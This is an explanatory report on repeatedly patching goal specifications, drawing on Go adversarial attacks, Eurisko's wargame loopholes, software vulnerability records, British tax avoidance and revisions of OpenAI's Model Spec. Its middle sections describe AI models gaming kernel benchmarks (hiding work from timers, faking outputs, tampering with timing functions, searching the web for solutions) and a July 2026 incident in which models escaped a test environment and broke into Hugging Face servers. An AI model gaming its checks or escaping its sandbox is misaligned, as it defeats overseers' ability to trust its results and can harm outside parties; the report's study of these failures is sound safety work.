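Changing the network's basic design did not remove the weakness. KataGo is a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble recognizing a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a strong Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new version of the ring attack still beat this program in 78% of games, even at 65,536 steps. The researchers suspect that Go programs are vulnerable because they learn mostly by playing against themselves, which gives them little experience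 of strange but effective strategies.

Although Go is finite, the termination proof for finite sets doesn't cover this loop, because training against an attack doesn't permanently rule it out. After training against an adversary, the defender usually still lost an occasional game to it.

Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think that a larger collection of attacks might be enough, because the defender quickly learned to resist any fixed adversary. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. A way to generate varied attacks with less computing power would allow many more rounds, but it would also help anyone attacking the finished program.

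### A loophole that two patches closed

While training the adversary that used the two-stone trick, the same researchers had to patch an actual goal specification. They had limited games to about 900 moves on a full-sized board and scored unfinished games by their final position. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to reach positions that counted as wins at the cut-off but that it would have gone on to lose if play had continued.

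They first changed the rule so that an unfinished game counted as a loss, worth −1. The share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. The adversary could still do better by stalling than by losing badly, because a heavy defeat could score as low as −1.35. The researchers then lowered the value of an unfinished game to −1.6, and the share fell to zero.

The patch deterred stalling, since the adversary could still stall but always did worse when it did. It worked on every form of stalling because the researchers could define stalling exactly, by counting moves. They also knew the worst possible score in a finished game, so they could set a penalty that was certain to be large enough. They could not define a dangerous ring exactly for the network, so they had to rely on the network to generalize from examples.

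### What the experiments held fixed

The three experiments changed some parts of the loop while leaving others alone:

| | Reward repair | Iterated RLHF | Nine rounds of Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Same length of training in each round | Same length of training in each round | Varying amounts of training, then new adversaries |
| Judge | The true reward, with random mistakes | One unchanging language model | The rules of Go |
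| Environment | One simulator per task | Instructions from one dataset | One game with fixed rules |

The judges made the loop easier than it would be in practice. With the simulated patients, a program read the true reward, and in Go, the rules determined the winner, so neither judge could be fooled. The language-model judge may well have had flaws, but the researchers treated its verdicts as correct, so exploiting those flaws would have counted as success. None of the experiments could therefore reproduce the case in which human evaluators wrongly thought that a robot hand was grasping an object. Successes under these conditions may not carry over to human judges, but the failures are more informative because better judgment would not have prevented them.

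Because the environments were fixed, no new options appeared between rounds either. In the Go experiment, the same moves were legal in the ninth round as in the first. The later attacks had been possible from the beginning, but the earlier searches had not found them.

The results differ most in what happened when the optimizer changed. Longer training caused no problems with the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards, but it exposed one with the insulin reward, and new adversaries beat a Go program that had just withstood eight older ones. A designer could not have predicted any of these results from the last round's scores. Designers can get a better indication by testing the finished specification with an optimizer stronger than any used in the loop, and with several that have different starting points.

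## Records of patching AI systems in training and use

In practice, people usually patch a specification because a system has already exploited it. They often change the optimizer or the test between rounds, so their records are harder to interpret than controlled experiments. But nobody planted the loopholes in these records, and some records cover several rounds of patching.

### A wargame that changed its rules

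One of the earliest records concerns Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover useful rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he used the program to enter the 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a futuristic naval wargame. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under rules that filled more than 100 pages. The organizers wanted fleets that made some sense as fleets, but the rules were only a proxy for this, and Eurisko searched for any fleet that would win.

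The game's designers had concluded from a computer model of the game that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet of this kind, and the program repeatedly altered it and simulated battles to see which version won. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), after some 10,000 battles it had arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko still had 46 of its 96 ships when its opponent had one left.

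Some of the fleet's strengths depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

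The organizers changed the rules for 1982:

| Strategy in 1981 | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Build fighters that reach the battle without a carrier | Such fighters became illegal |
| Use warships as fuel tenders, and swap them with damaged ships at the front | Swapping places took longer |
| Leave the unhittable ship at the front during repairs | Repairs became illegal |

Lenat gave two accounts of the last change. In one, the organizers banned the unhittable ship. In the other, they banned repairs, which left players with little reason to build it. Banning repairs is the better patch because it also covers any other ship that could hold the line in the same way.

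Lenat judged that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Under the new rules, for example, a fleet benefited when a damaged ship sank itself, because the ship would otherwise have reduced the whole fleet's agility. He gave no count, but if he was right, each patch created more than one new loophole on average, and in that case patching may never end.

Eurisko won again with a fleet that was almost the opposite of its first, since most of the ships were fast and had no armour. The organizers had published the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too little time in 1981, but that Eurisko had since learned general lessons that still applied after the rules changed. One was that the best design was usually near an extreme but not at it.

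The organizers planned further changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could jettison. But they also asked Lenat not to come back, and said they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won. He stayed away, which ended the cycle before anyone could learn whether another round of patches would have been enough.

Nearly all of this comes from Lenat, including much of Johnson's article. Lenat helped the program by deleting bad rules of thumb each morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory. This matters a good deal for claims about machine discovery but less for patching, because the rule book had those loopholes regardless of who found them. A player with a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981.

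Eurisko also exploited a specification that Lenat had written himself. The program gave each of its concepts and rules of thumb a score for how useful it had been. Johnson describes a new rule whose score kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the highest-scoring concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### Programs that cheat the clock

The best modern record concerns kernels, programs that each do one calculation on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI systems. Fast kernels save a lot of money, and since 2025 several teams have used language models to write them. Teams usually score a new kernel by dividing an existing program's running time by the new kernel's, provided that both give the same answers. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 kernel-writing tasks.

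The speed and correctness of code should be favourable goals for a designer because, unlike human happiness, they have fairly exact definitions. But the program that measures them usually runs on the same computer as the code it measures, and that code can interfere with it.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said could make CUDA programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders could not reproduce the results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

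A few months later, *CUDA-L1* (2025) described four more exploits, from a language model trained by reinforcement learning on KernelBench:

| Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|
| Run the work on a parallel stream of operations that the timer does not cover | Stop the clock only after every stream has finished |
| Return a placeholder, and do the calculation only during the correctness check | Reject any output that is not ordinary, fully calculated data |
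| Make the task smaller, for instance by processing fewer items | Tell the model to leave the task's settings alone |
| Save an answer and return it when new data has the same memory address | Tell the model not to reuse results |

A few saved answers passed the correctness check even though the new data was different, because the check allows small errors.

The model used parallel streams to cheat in 82 of its 250 programs, which raised the average apparent speedup to 18 times. The researchers later reported an average of 3.12 times. These figures come from different versions of the system, so the patch may not explain the whole difference, but the original figure was badly misleading.

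The researchers also added two defences that do not depend on a particular exploit. Whenever a score jumps, a second language model inspects the program, guided by the three most similar cases in a database of past exploits. The second defence caps the reward at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For example, if the average speedup is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a fake speedup of 50 earns no more than a real one of 3.5. The cap limits how strongly training favours an extreme cheat, but it does not deter cheating by itself because the cheat still scores well above average.

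### New routes to the same result

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) presents a later benchmark with defences against all the exploits in the table except making the task smaller. When AI agents wrote programs for it, these and other defences rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). The agents still used parallel streams in 100 of these and saved answers in 67.

Some programs also hid work from the timer by moving it to background threads, and 134 tampered with functions such as the one that reports elapsed time. A more elaborate exploit used a feature that records a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. The program did the real calculation while making the recording, and so passed the correctness check. But the recording was empty, so the replays that the benchmark timed did almost nothing.

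The patches also became more elaborate. The benchmark shifts the data by 256 bytes before every run to stop programs from recognizing it by its memory address. It also has a language model read each program for suspicious code. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which source code reviewers could not easily inspect.

The most common violation, with 259 cases, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task called for. This isn't always clearly cheating, and designers have not fully settled when they want to allow it. The benchmark permits it if the answers stay within tight limits, because some tasks don't need the extra precision. In their work on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues set their threshold for a successful exploit high enough to exclude a few such programs as arguably legitimate.

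In other exploits, a model passes off the existing program as a new one. In *Kevin* (2025), a model in training copied the existing program, so the researchers gave zero to any code that mentioned the relevant parts of the standard library. The model also wrote broken kernels that switched to the existing program when they failed, so the researchers banned the words "try" and "except", which Python uses to handle errors. When the model defined its program as a copy of the existing one with nothing added, they banned "pass", which Python programmers use to leave a definition empty.

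Bans on words are easy to enforce, but they are both too broad and too narrow. For example, they reject legitimate programs that handle errors, but miss empty definitions that contain a line of descriptive text instead of the word "pass".

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists subtler versions. One program used the existing operation to get the answer, then ran a new kernel that only copied it. Others ran a new kernel and ignored its result, or defined one and never used it. All these programs contain a new kernel, so they would satisfy a rule that only requires one. They came from a different model, so they are not a response to the bans in *Kevin*. But in both cases reusing the existing program was easier, because it already gives correct answers and a faster one is hard to write.

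Blocking all these exploits would still leave a problem that *Dr. Kernel* calls lazy optimization. A model may make some trivial part of a program correct and leave the slow parts unchanged, which breaks no rule but is of very little use to the designer.

### Checks that need no list of exploits

Some patches do not require the designer to know how a program cheats. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing each program's measured speed with the chip's physical limits. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. If a program seems to finish sooner than the chip could perform them, something is wrong, whether the program tampered with the timer or used a trick nobody has seen before.

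*SOL-ExecBench* calculates a limit of this kind for every task and flags any faster result for investigation. The check catches only cheats that report a time faster than the limit. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the existing program takes 10, a faked time of 5 milliseconds looks plausible. An honest program can also beat the limit, because the calculation ignores patterns in the data that sometimes allow a shortcut.

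The start-up Wafer added another general check after one of its generated programs requested more memory than the chip allowed, failed silently, and read whatever data was at the address. Wafer now requires a program to produce identical output on every run, because leftover data usually changes between runs. Some legitimate GPU programs would also fail this test, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

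These checks work because speed has a physical limit and correct programs usually give repeatable answers. A designer who wants helpful advice or a clean house has no comparable limit to check against.

### Fourteen rounds on one benchmark

The automated loop that Zhong and colleagues ran on KernelBench gives the most detailed record of successive patches. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. To measure progress, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports, including those on CUDA-L1 and Kevin. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 133 programs that used these exploits, and another 49 that cheated in any way it could think of. They then ran the same programs against the verifier as it stood after different rounds:

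| Patches included | Known exploits that worked | Other attacks that worked | Honest programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Up to round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Up to round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Up to round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Up to round 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The rebound in round 5 comes from a repair the researchers made later. The fixer's patches had blocked a standard way of loading honest programs, so the researchers removed two overly broad defences from each version of the verifier, and the table shows the results after that change. With the broad defences in place, the round 5 verifier stopped all but 5% of the known exploits, but it also rejected every honest program. Much of its protection came from a ban that made the benchmark useless. By round 8, the other patches gave enough protection without the ban.

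The loop briefly corrected this mistake on its own. In round 11, the fixer wrote an honest program to test the verifier, saw the program rejected, and narrowed the defence responsible. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs. But the fixers for different tasks shared their patches, and over the next two rounds this fixer copied the broad version of the defence back from the others, which returned the acceptance rate to zero. A loop can undo its own repairs in this way if it never checks for lost options.

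The final figure of 0% means only that the patches stopped every program in a fixed collection, because the researchers did not write new attacks against the patched verifier. In the Go experiments, patched programs usually resisted old attacks but lost to new ones. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if it produced an apparent speedup of at least 12 times, so the verifier may still accept programs that fake smaller speedups.

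The hacker inside the loop, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The loop did much worse when the hacker could not read the code and fixers did not share patches. It stopped after two rounds because the hacker could not come up with new attacks, although 52% of the known exploits still worked. After patching, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same rate as before.

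The list of GPU exploits was therefore still growing in mid-2026. *SOL-ExecBench* still requires a person to review any program that might become a new baseline, because new exploits occasionally appear. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe live competitions with public evaluation code in which several exploits got past the verifier, and they treat the problem as unsolved. Still, most new exploits resemble old ones. They hide work from the timer, get around the correctness check or reuse the existing program. A patch that addresses one of these aims, such as running the new and existing programs in separate processes, is more likely to stop the next variation than a ban on one piece of code.

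### Failures that leave no record

Developers can record only the exploits that somebody notices. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 20% over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it ahead of much larger models. The developers became suspicious because its results on other tests had not improved. They easily fixed the exploit but later documented others, including one in which the model searched the web for solutions. Developers might have mistaken a 1% rise for ordinary progress.

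Outsiders discovered some of the GPU exploits. Third parties questioned Sakana's results, and GitHub users reported the placeholder trick in CUDA-L1. Without this scrutiny, both exploits would have counted as successes. A company that never publishes its programs doesn't get this help, and it can choose which failures to disclose. A long list of patched exploits may therefore reflect careful inspection and openness more than an unusually bad system.

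Automated detectors have gaps too. Zhong and colleagues asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 computing tasks from five benchmarks, and found that 323, or 16%, were hackable. A language model judged which successful attempts were cheats. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks it flagged and found no false alarms. That check could not detect cheats that the language model mistook for honest work, so the true figure may be higher.

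Sometimes a verifier has no access to the evidence it needs. One task asks an agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. An agent can delete the file without overwriting it, and the verifier can't detect the difference because it has no access to the underlying disk. No patch to the verifier can close this loophole, so the designers would have to give it access to more information or drop the task.

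### Whether newer models hack less

A fall in reward hacking from one generation of models to the next might suggest that developers' patches are working, but the published figures on GPU code don't establish one. In 2025, CUDA-L1 used parallel streams to cheat in 33% of its programs. In 2026, 2.5% of submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* did so. However, CUDA-L1's training directly rewarded this exploit, while the later benchmark disallowed parallel streams. Neither figure shows how the same model would have behaved in the other setting.

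The rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the kind of task. In 2025, the evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that a model in training may exploit a judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, so a lower rate for a later model on easier tasks would not show that the later model was more honest.

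When Zhong and colleagues told models to attack the unpatched KernelBench verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 61% of the time. These figures measure how well the models cheat when told to, not how often they would cheat on their own. A new model could score higher on the same test because it is better at finding loopholes, yet be less inclined to use them. *EvilGenie* (2025), which is closer to ordinary use, reports explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of them and Google's Gemini CLI.

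Patching also makes the comparison between models less reliable. If developers repair a benchmark before testing the next model, the rate may fall only because fewer loopholes are left. If they leave the benchmark unchanged, the rate may fall because they trained the new model to avoid those particular loopholes, which shows that an instance patch worked but not that the model will behave better elsewhere.

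One solution is to use tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Zhong and two colleagues built such tasks in 2025 by altering the tests that a program had to pass. Any model that passes must have cheated, so detection does not depend on a fallible judge. Developers could give each generation of models fresh tasks of this kind, with the same instructions and number of attempts. Impossible tasks probably lead to more cheating than ordinary ones, so the cheating rate would be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they cheat in normal work.

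There is better evidence on whether patches made with a weaker model can resist a stronger one. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on general computing work, Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the results:

| Test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on its own ideas | 39% succeed | 17% succeed |
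| Attacks based on known human ideas | 50% succeed | 39% succeed |
| Honest attempts | 76% pass | 65% pass |

The patches helped against a more capable optimizer, but they left many loopholes open and rejected some honest work. They were least effective against people's ideas, which included exploits that the weaker model had missed. The researchers write that new exploits appear with every generation, and they recommend updating the hacker periodically as models improve.

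### The July 2026 incident

Most of these exploits did no damage beyond misleading benchmark scores and wasted training. A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they reached the benchmark's solutions. *Your AIs don't do what you want* calls this one of the most egregious examples of reward hacking in the wild. During the incident, the agents found a second communication channel after losing the first.

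In findings published in August 2026, METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked, not stealing the answers. If so, moving the answers somewhere safer would have blocked one route without removing the agents' reason to look for another.

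## Records from written rules and software: whether the flaws run out

Programmers have patched operating systems for decades, and legislatures have patched tax codes for even longer. These records are long enough to show whether the number of exploitable flaws shrinks. AI developers also write and revise rule books for their models' behaviour, but that record covers only a few years.

### Sparse or dense

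A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers meant to prevent, such as reveal private files. Security researchers disagree about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If a program has 20, fixing one removes 5% of them, and attackers soon have noticeably fewer to find. If it has 20,000, fixing one removes 0.005%, and an attacker who loses one can easily find another.

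Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), argues that the answer determines whether publishing a fix does any good. An announcement tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install the fix. Let C₁ be the cost of the attacks that follow an announcement, C₂ the extra cost if attackers discover the flaw first and use it in secret, and p the chance that they would ever discover it by themselves. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

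p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁

If C₁ is 100 and C₂ is 25, p has to be above 80%. When flaws are dense, the chance that an attacker will find any particular one is close to zero, so publishing the fix does more harm than good. (The calculation doesn't apply to a flaw that attackers are already using.)

Rescorla used ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, to check whether fixes were using up the flaws in four software releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If they were, people should have found fewer flaws each quarter as a release aged, but he saw no reliable decline in any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

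Rescorla found a downward trend when he pooled all 1,391 flaws in his data. However, pooling exaggerates the trend, because programs released near the end of the study could not yet contain old flaws. Even this favourable estimate implied that finding half the flaws took about 2.5 years, and Rescorla could not rule out that the number of undiscovered flaws was holding steady or growing.

In a reply on a security mailing list, Whelan (2004) compared the argument to giving up bailing out a leaking ship because the water level isn't falling. The level may be constant only because the crew bails as fast as the water comes in. The comparison suits a program that keeps gaining new code. It fits Rescorla's four releases less well, since he treated each release as having a fixed set of flaws from the day it shipped.

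### The OpenBSD study

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They searched old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared, which ICAT did not reliably record. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in the May 1998 release.

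Those original flaws are the best test of whether fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, because new code cannot add to them. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was statistically significant but slow. Even among the original flaws that people found, half took more than two and a half years to find.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down, and only one fitted acceptably. They used it to estimate that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42. This estimate is much less certain than the decline in discoveries. In the model's usual form, discoveries become ever rarer but their total never levels off, so the model is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

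The number of original flaws in OpenBSD seems to have fallen, but later versions introduced the remaining 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities, even though 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since 1998. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age, but that developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

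All these studies are limited because they count discoveries without data on how hard people were looking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its testers find 5% of them, or five, a month. After they have fixed 50, the same effort finds two or three a month. If they quadruple their effort instead, they find ten a month, and the program appears to be getting worse although half its flaws are gone. Conversely, if people lose interest in an old program, they find fewer flaws and it looks safer than it is.

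### What AI found in Firefox

The effort to find bugs changed abruptly in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 100 in Firefox, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla, Firefox's developer, then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this one evaluation.

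Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs each month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Of the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Attackers usually have to combine several bugs, even highly rated ones, to get past the browser's layers of defence.

One of the bugs Mozilla fixed was 20 years old, so it was in Firefox throughout the period in which Shi and colleagues found security improving. But their data could include only flaws reported by 2020. The decline they measured was real for the searchers of the time, but it did not show what a better searcher would find. Similarly, the Go program resisted its old adversaries but lost to new ones.

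Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find every one. Its reasons were that the model had found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and that Firefox's modular design lets people reason about whether each part is correct. Mozilla expects AI to erase the advantage of attackers who can spend months looking for a single flaw. It added in a footnote that this could change if AI tools write so much code that people no longer understand it.

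The number of defects in a given version of Firefox is certainly finite. How soon anyone can find them all is harder to say, and the later record is mixed:

- In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet reached the bottom of Firefox's latent bugs. Its scans were concentrating on selected files and functions.
- In August, outside researchers were still reporting high-impact flaws, which Mozilla (2026) listed in its advisory for Firefox 154.
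- In October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) warns against comparing this with the totals for earlier releases, because Mozilla had begun to list separately bugs that it used to group together.
- By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

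These later flaws might be in new code, in old code that the first scans skipped, or in code that Mythos Preview scanned without detecting any flaws. Only the last possibility would count strongly against Mozilla's claim. Scanning one frozen version of Firefox with each new model would distinguish these possibilities.

Meanwhile, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's engineers spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Two consecutive releases of Google's Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases together, according to Root.cz's *Chrome díky AI opravil přes tisíc bezpečnostních chyb ve dvou vydáních*. A backlog of existing bugs would produce a surge like this, but the surge should fade as developers clear the backlog, and by November it had not clearly faded.

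### Whether different searchers find the same flaws

The dispute over the density of flaws partly depends on how often independent searchers find the same ones. If they often do, there are probably few to find, and fixing one deprives attackers of a flaw they might have used. In a 2004 exchange about Rescorla's paper, a critic said that in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and nobody had studied it enough.

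Some evidence now supports the critic's view. The maintainers of curl and HAProxy, two widely used networking programs, have seen people report exactly the same flaw several days in a row, according to etn.se's *New problem*. But many of those people may be using the same few AI models, which would tend to find the same flaws. The duplicate reports would then show that these models find a limited set, and a different model could still find others. In the Go experiments, all nine successive adversaries used the ring attack, but KataGo also had the unrelated two-stone weakness.

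Curl's record also shows that better searching can keep finding real flaws for a while. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025 and that 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a May post in which Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024.

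### A fix for a whole class, and the cost of publishing fixes

The clearest success in Mozilla's account came from a class patch. Firefox runs each website in a restricted process called a sandbox. Researchers had repeatedly escaped from it by altering "prototypes", the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing these escapes one at a time. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI bug-hunters, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape, all of which had failed. These failures are better evidence that the patch worked than a low count of reports, which could mean only that the models hadn't tried.

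The risk that worried Rescorla remains. A fix can appear in Firefox's public code before users receive it, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, describes a laboratory test in which researchers at Epoch AI had a language model build attacks from the information available when each version came out. The model compromised six versions of Firefox by combining several flaws. Mozilla now plans to stagger some fixes so that attackers have fewer clues to both parts of a combined attack at the same time.

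Software suits patching for two reasons. First, many vulnerabilities have an exact symptom. Mozilla's AI system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, and a standard tool detects whether the program has misused its memory. Second, developers can stop adding code to a program. If they do, and their fixes introduce no new flaws, the number of flaws can only fall, and the termination proof for finite sets applies. A goal specification, however, has to cover people, tasks and technologies that nobody can keep from changing.

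### Bonuses paid in gold

Tax law has neither advantage. Even if Parliament never changed a word of it, people would keep inventing transactions for it to cover.

British employers have to pay national insurance contributions, a kind of payroll tax, on wages. For many years they owed nothing on most payments in kind, so some paid bonuses in gold bullion, which employees could sell immediately. The government blocked particular assets, and tax advisers moved on to others, including fine wine, platinum sponge and oriental carpets. Each replacement was a nearest unblocked strategy, because employers still wanted employees to end up with cash, and banning one asset did not change that aim.

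Parliament then tried a class patch. The Finance Act 1998 introduced the term "readily convertible assets" for anything that employees could easily turn into money, including through arrangements made for the purpose. The term covered both gold and carpets, but tax avoidance on bonuses continued. In 2004, UBS and Deutsche Bank used an exemption for shares that employees might have to give up. They paid bonuses in shares of specially created companies and attached short-lived conditions that had no business purpose. The UK Supreme Court rejected both schemes in 2016.

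In December 2004, the minister responsible, Dawn Primarolo, announced that the government would close any further schemes it discovered for avoiding tax on pay, with effect from the day of her announcement. This patch reduced the expected profit from all loopholes, including those nobody had found, because users could no longer count on keeping the tax they saved before a ban. In the terms used for AI systems, she aimed for deterrence instead of elimination. But retrospective laws are unpopular for good reason, because people need to know what the law is when they act.

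### General anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it complies with every specific rule. Legislatures adopt such rules because specific bans come too late, don't stop the next scheme and make the tax code longer, which can create new loopholes. Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, applies to arrangements that have tax avoidance as a main purpose if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

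That test doesn't list assets or transactions, so someone has to decide what is reasonable. The tax authority must consult an independent advisory panel before it applies the rule. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, about a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion, and found the scheme unreasonable. Advisers had found another way to use gold after more than two decades of specific patches, and the general rule could apply to it without having described it in advance.

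It is hard to tell how much avoidance such rules prevent. Official estimates of the tax that Britain loses to avoidance have fallen since the mid-2000s, but the fall cannot all be due to the general rule, because the government also made promoters disclose their schemes, made users pay disputed tax in advance and introduced penalties for promoters. The rule's main effect may be on schemes that advisers never sell, which leave no record.

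Australia's old general rule against tax avoidance, section 260 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, was broadly worded but did not stop schemes that judges were unwilling to recognise as abuse. Read literally, it would have cancelled many ordinary transactions. In the 1970s, the High Court narrowed it, holding that it did not apply to taxpayers who merely chose an option that the tax law offered them. In *Cridland* (1977), a university student had bought a small interest in a farming trust so that he could pay tax as a farmer and average his income over several years. Thousands of students had done the same, and the court allowed it. Avoidance flourished, and Parliament replaced the rule in 1981.

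A general rule therefore replaces the difficulty of writing detailed rules with the difficulty of judging cases. For an AI system, such a rule might be "do not exploit loopholes", enforced by an evaluator who can tell when the system has done so. This may well cover more than any list of bans. But courts usually judge a few disputed tax schemes after the event, with time to hear both sides. An evaluator used in training judges a vast number of strategies, and an optimizer can search for the ones the evaluator misjudges. Courts can also make the taxpayer pay the money back, whereas some harms caused by an AI system can't be undone.

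### Revising a rule book for AI

The Model Spec is OpenAI's written description of how it wants its models to behave. It includes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and a much longer one in February 2025, then revised it again in April, September, October and December of that year.

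Several of these revisions responded more to new uses than to flaws in the old text. In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance for models that act as agents, covering how far they may go without permission and how they should limit side effects. A chatbot that can only write text does not need rules about actions such as deleting files. Later revisions dealt with users in mental distress and with teenagers. These additions resemble the inflow of new loopholes in the growing-strategy model.

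A correct rule also doesn't ensure correct behaviour. The February 2025 version of the rule book already told models not to flatter users. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company traced this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rule book had no loophole allowing flattery, but the reward, another part of the goal specification, favoured it.

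### Stress tests of written specifications

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, searched systematically for flaws instead of waiting for complaints. They started from about 3,300 values that Anthropic's models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two of them. For example, a request for business advice might set profit against fairness to poorer customers. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how strongly each answer favoured one value over the other.

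The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers suspected that models disagree most where the specifications contradict themselves or leave room for interpretation, and they tested this with OpenAI's models and the Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common as usual on requests that produced high disagreement. The language models that checked the answers agreed only moderately on what the Model Spec required, so some of these apparent violations reflect unclear rules.

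The 70,000 figure is not a count of separate flaws, because one vague principle could produce thousands of disagreements that a single clarification could settle. The researchers also did not revise the specification and rerun the test, so the study cannot show whether revision reduces the number of flaws.

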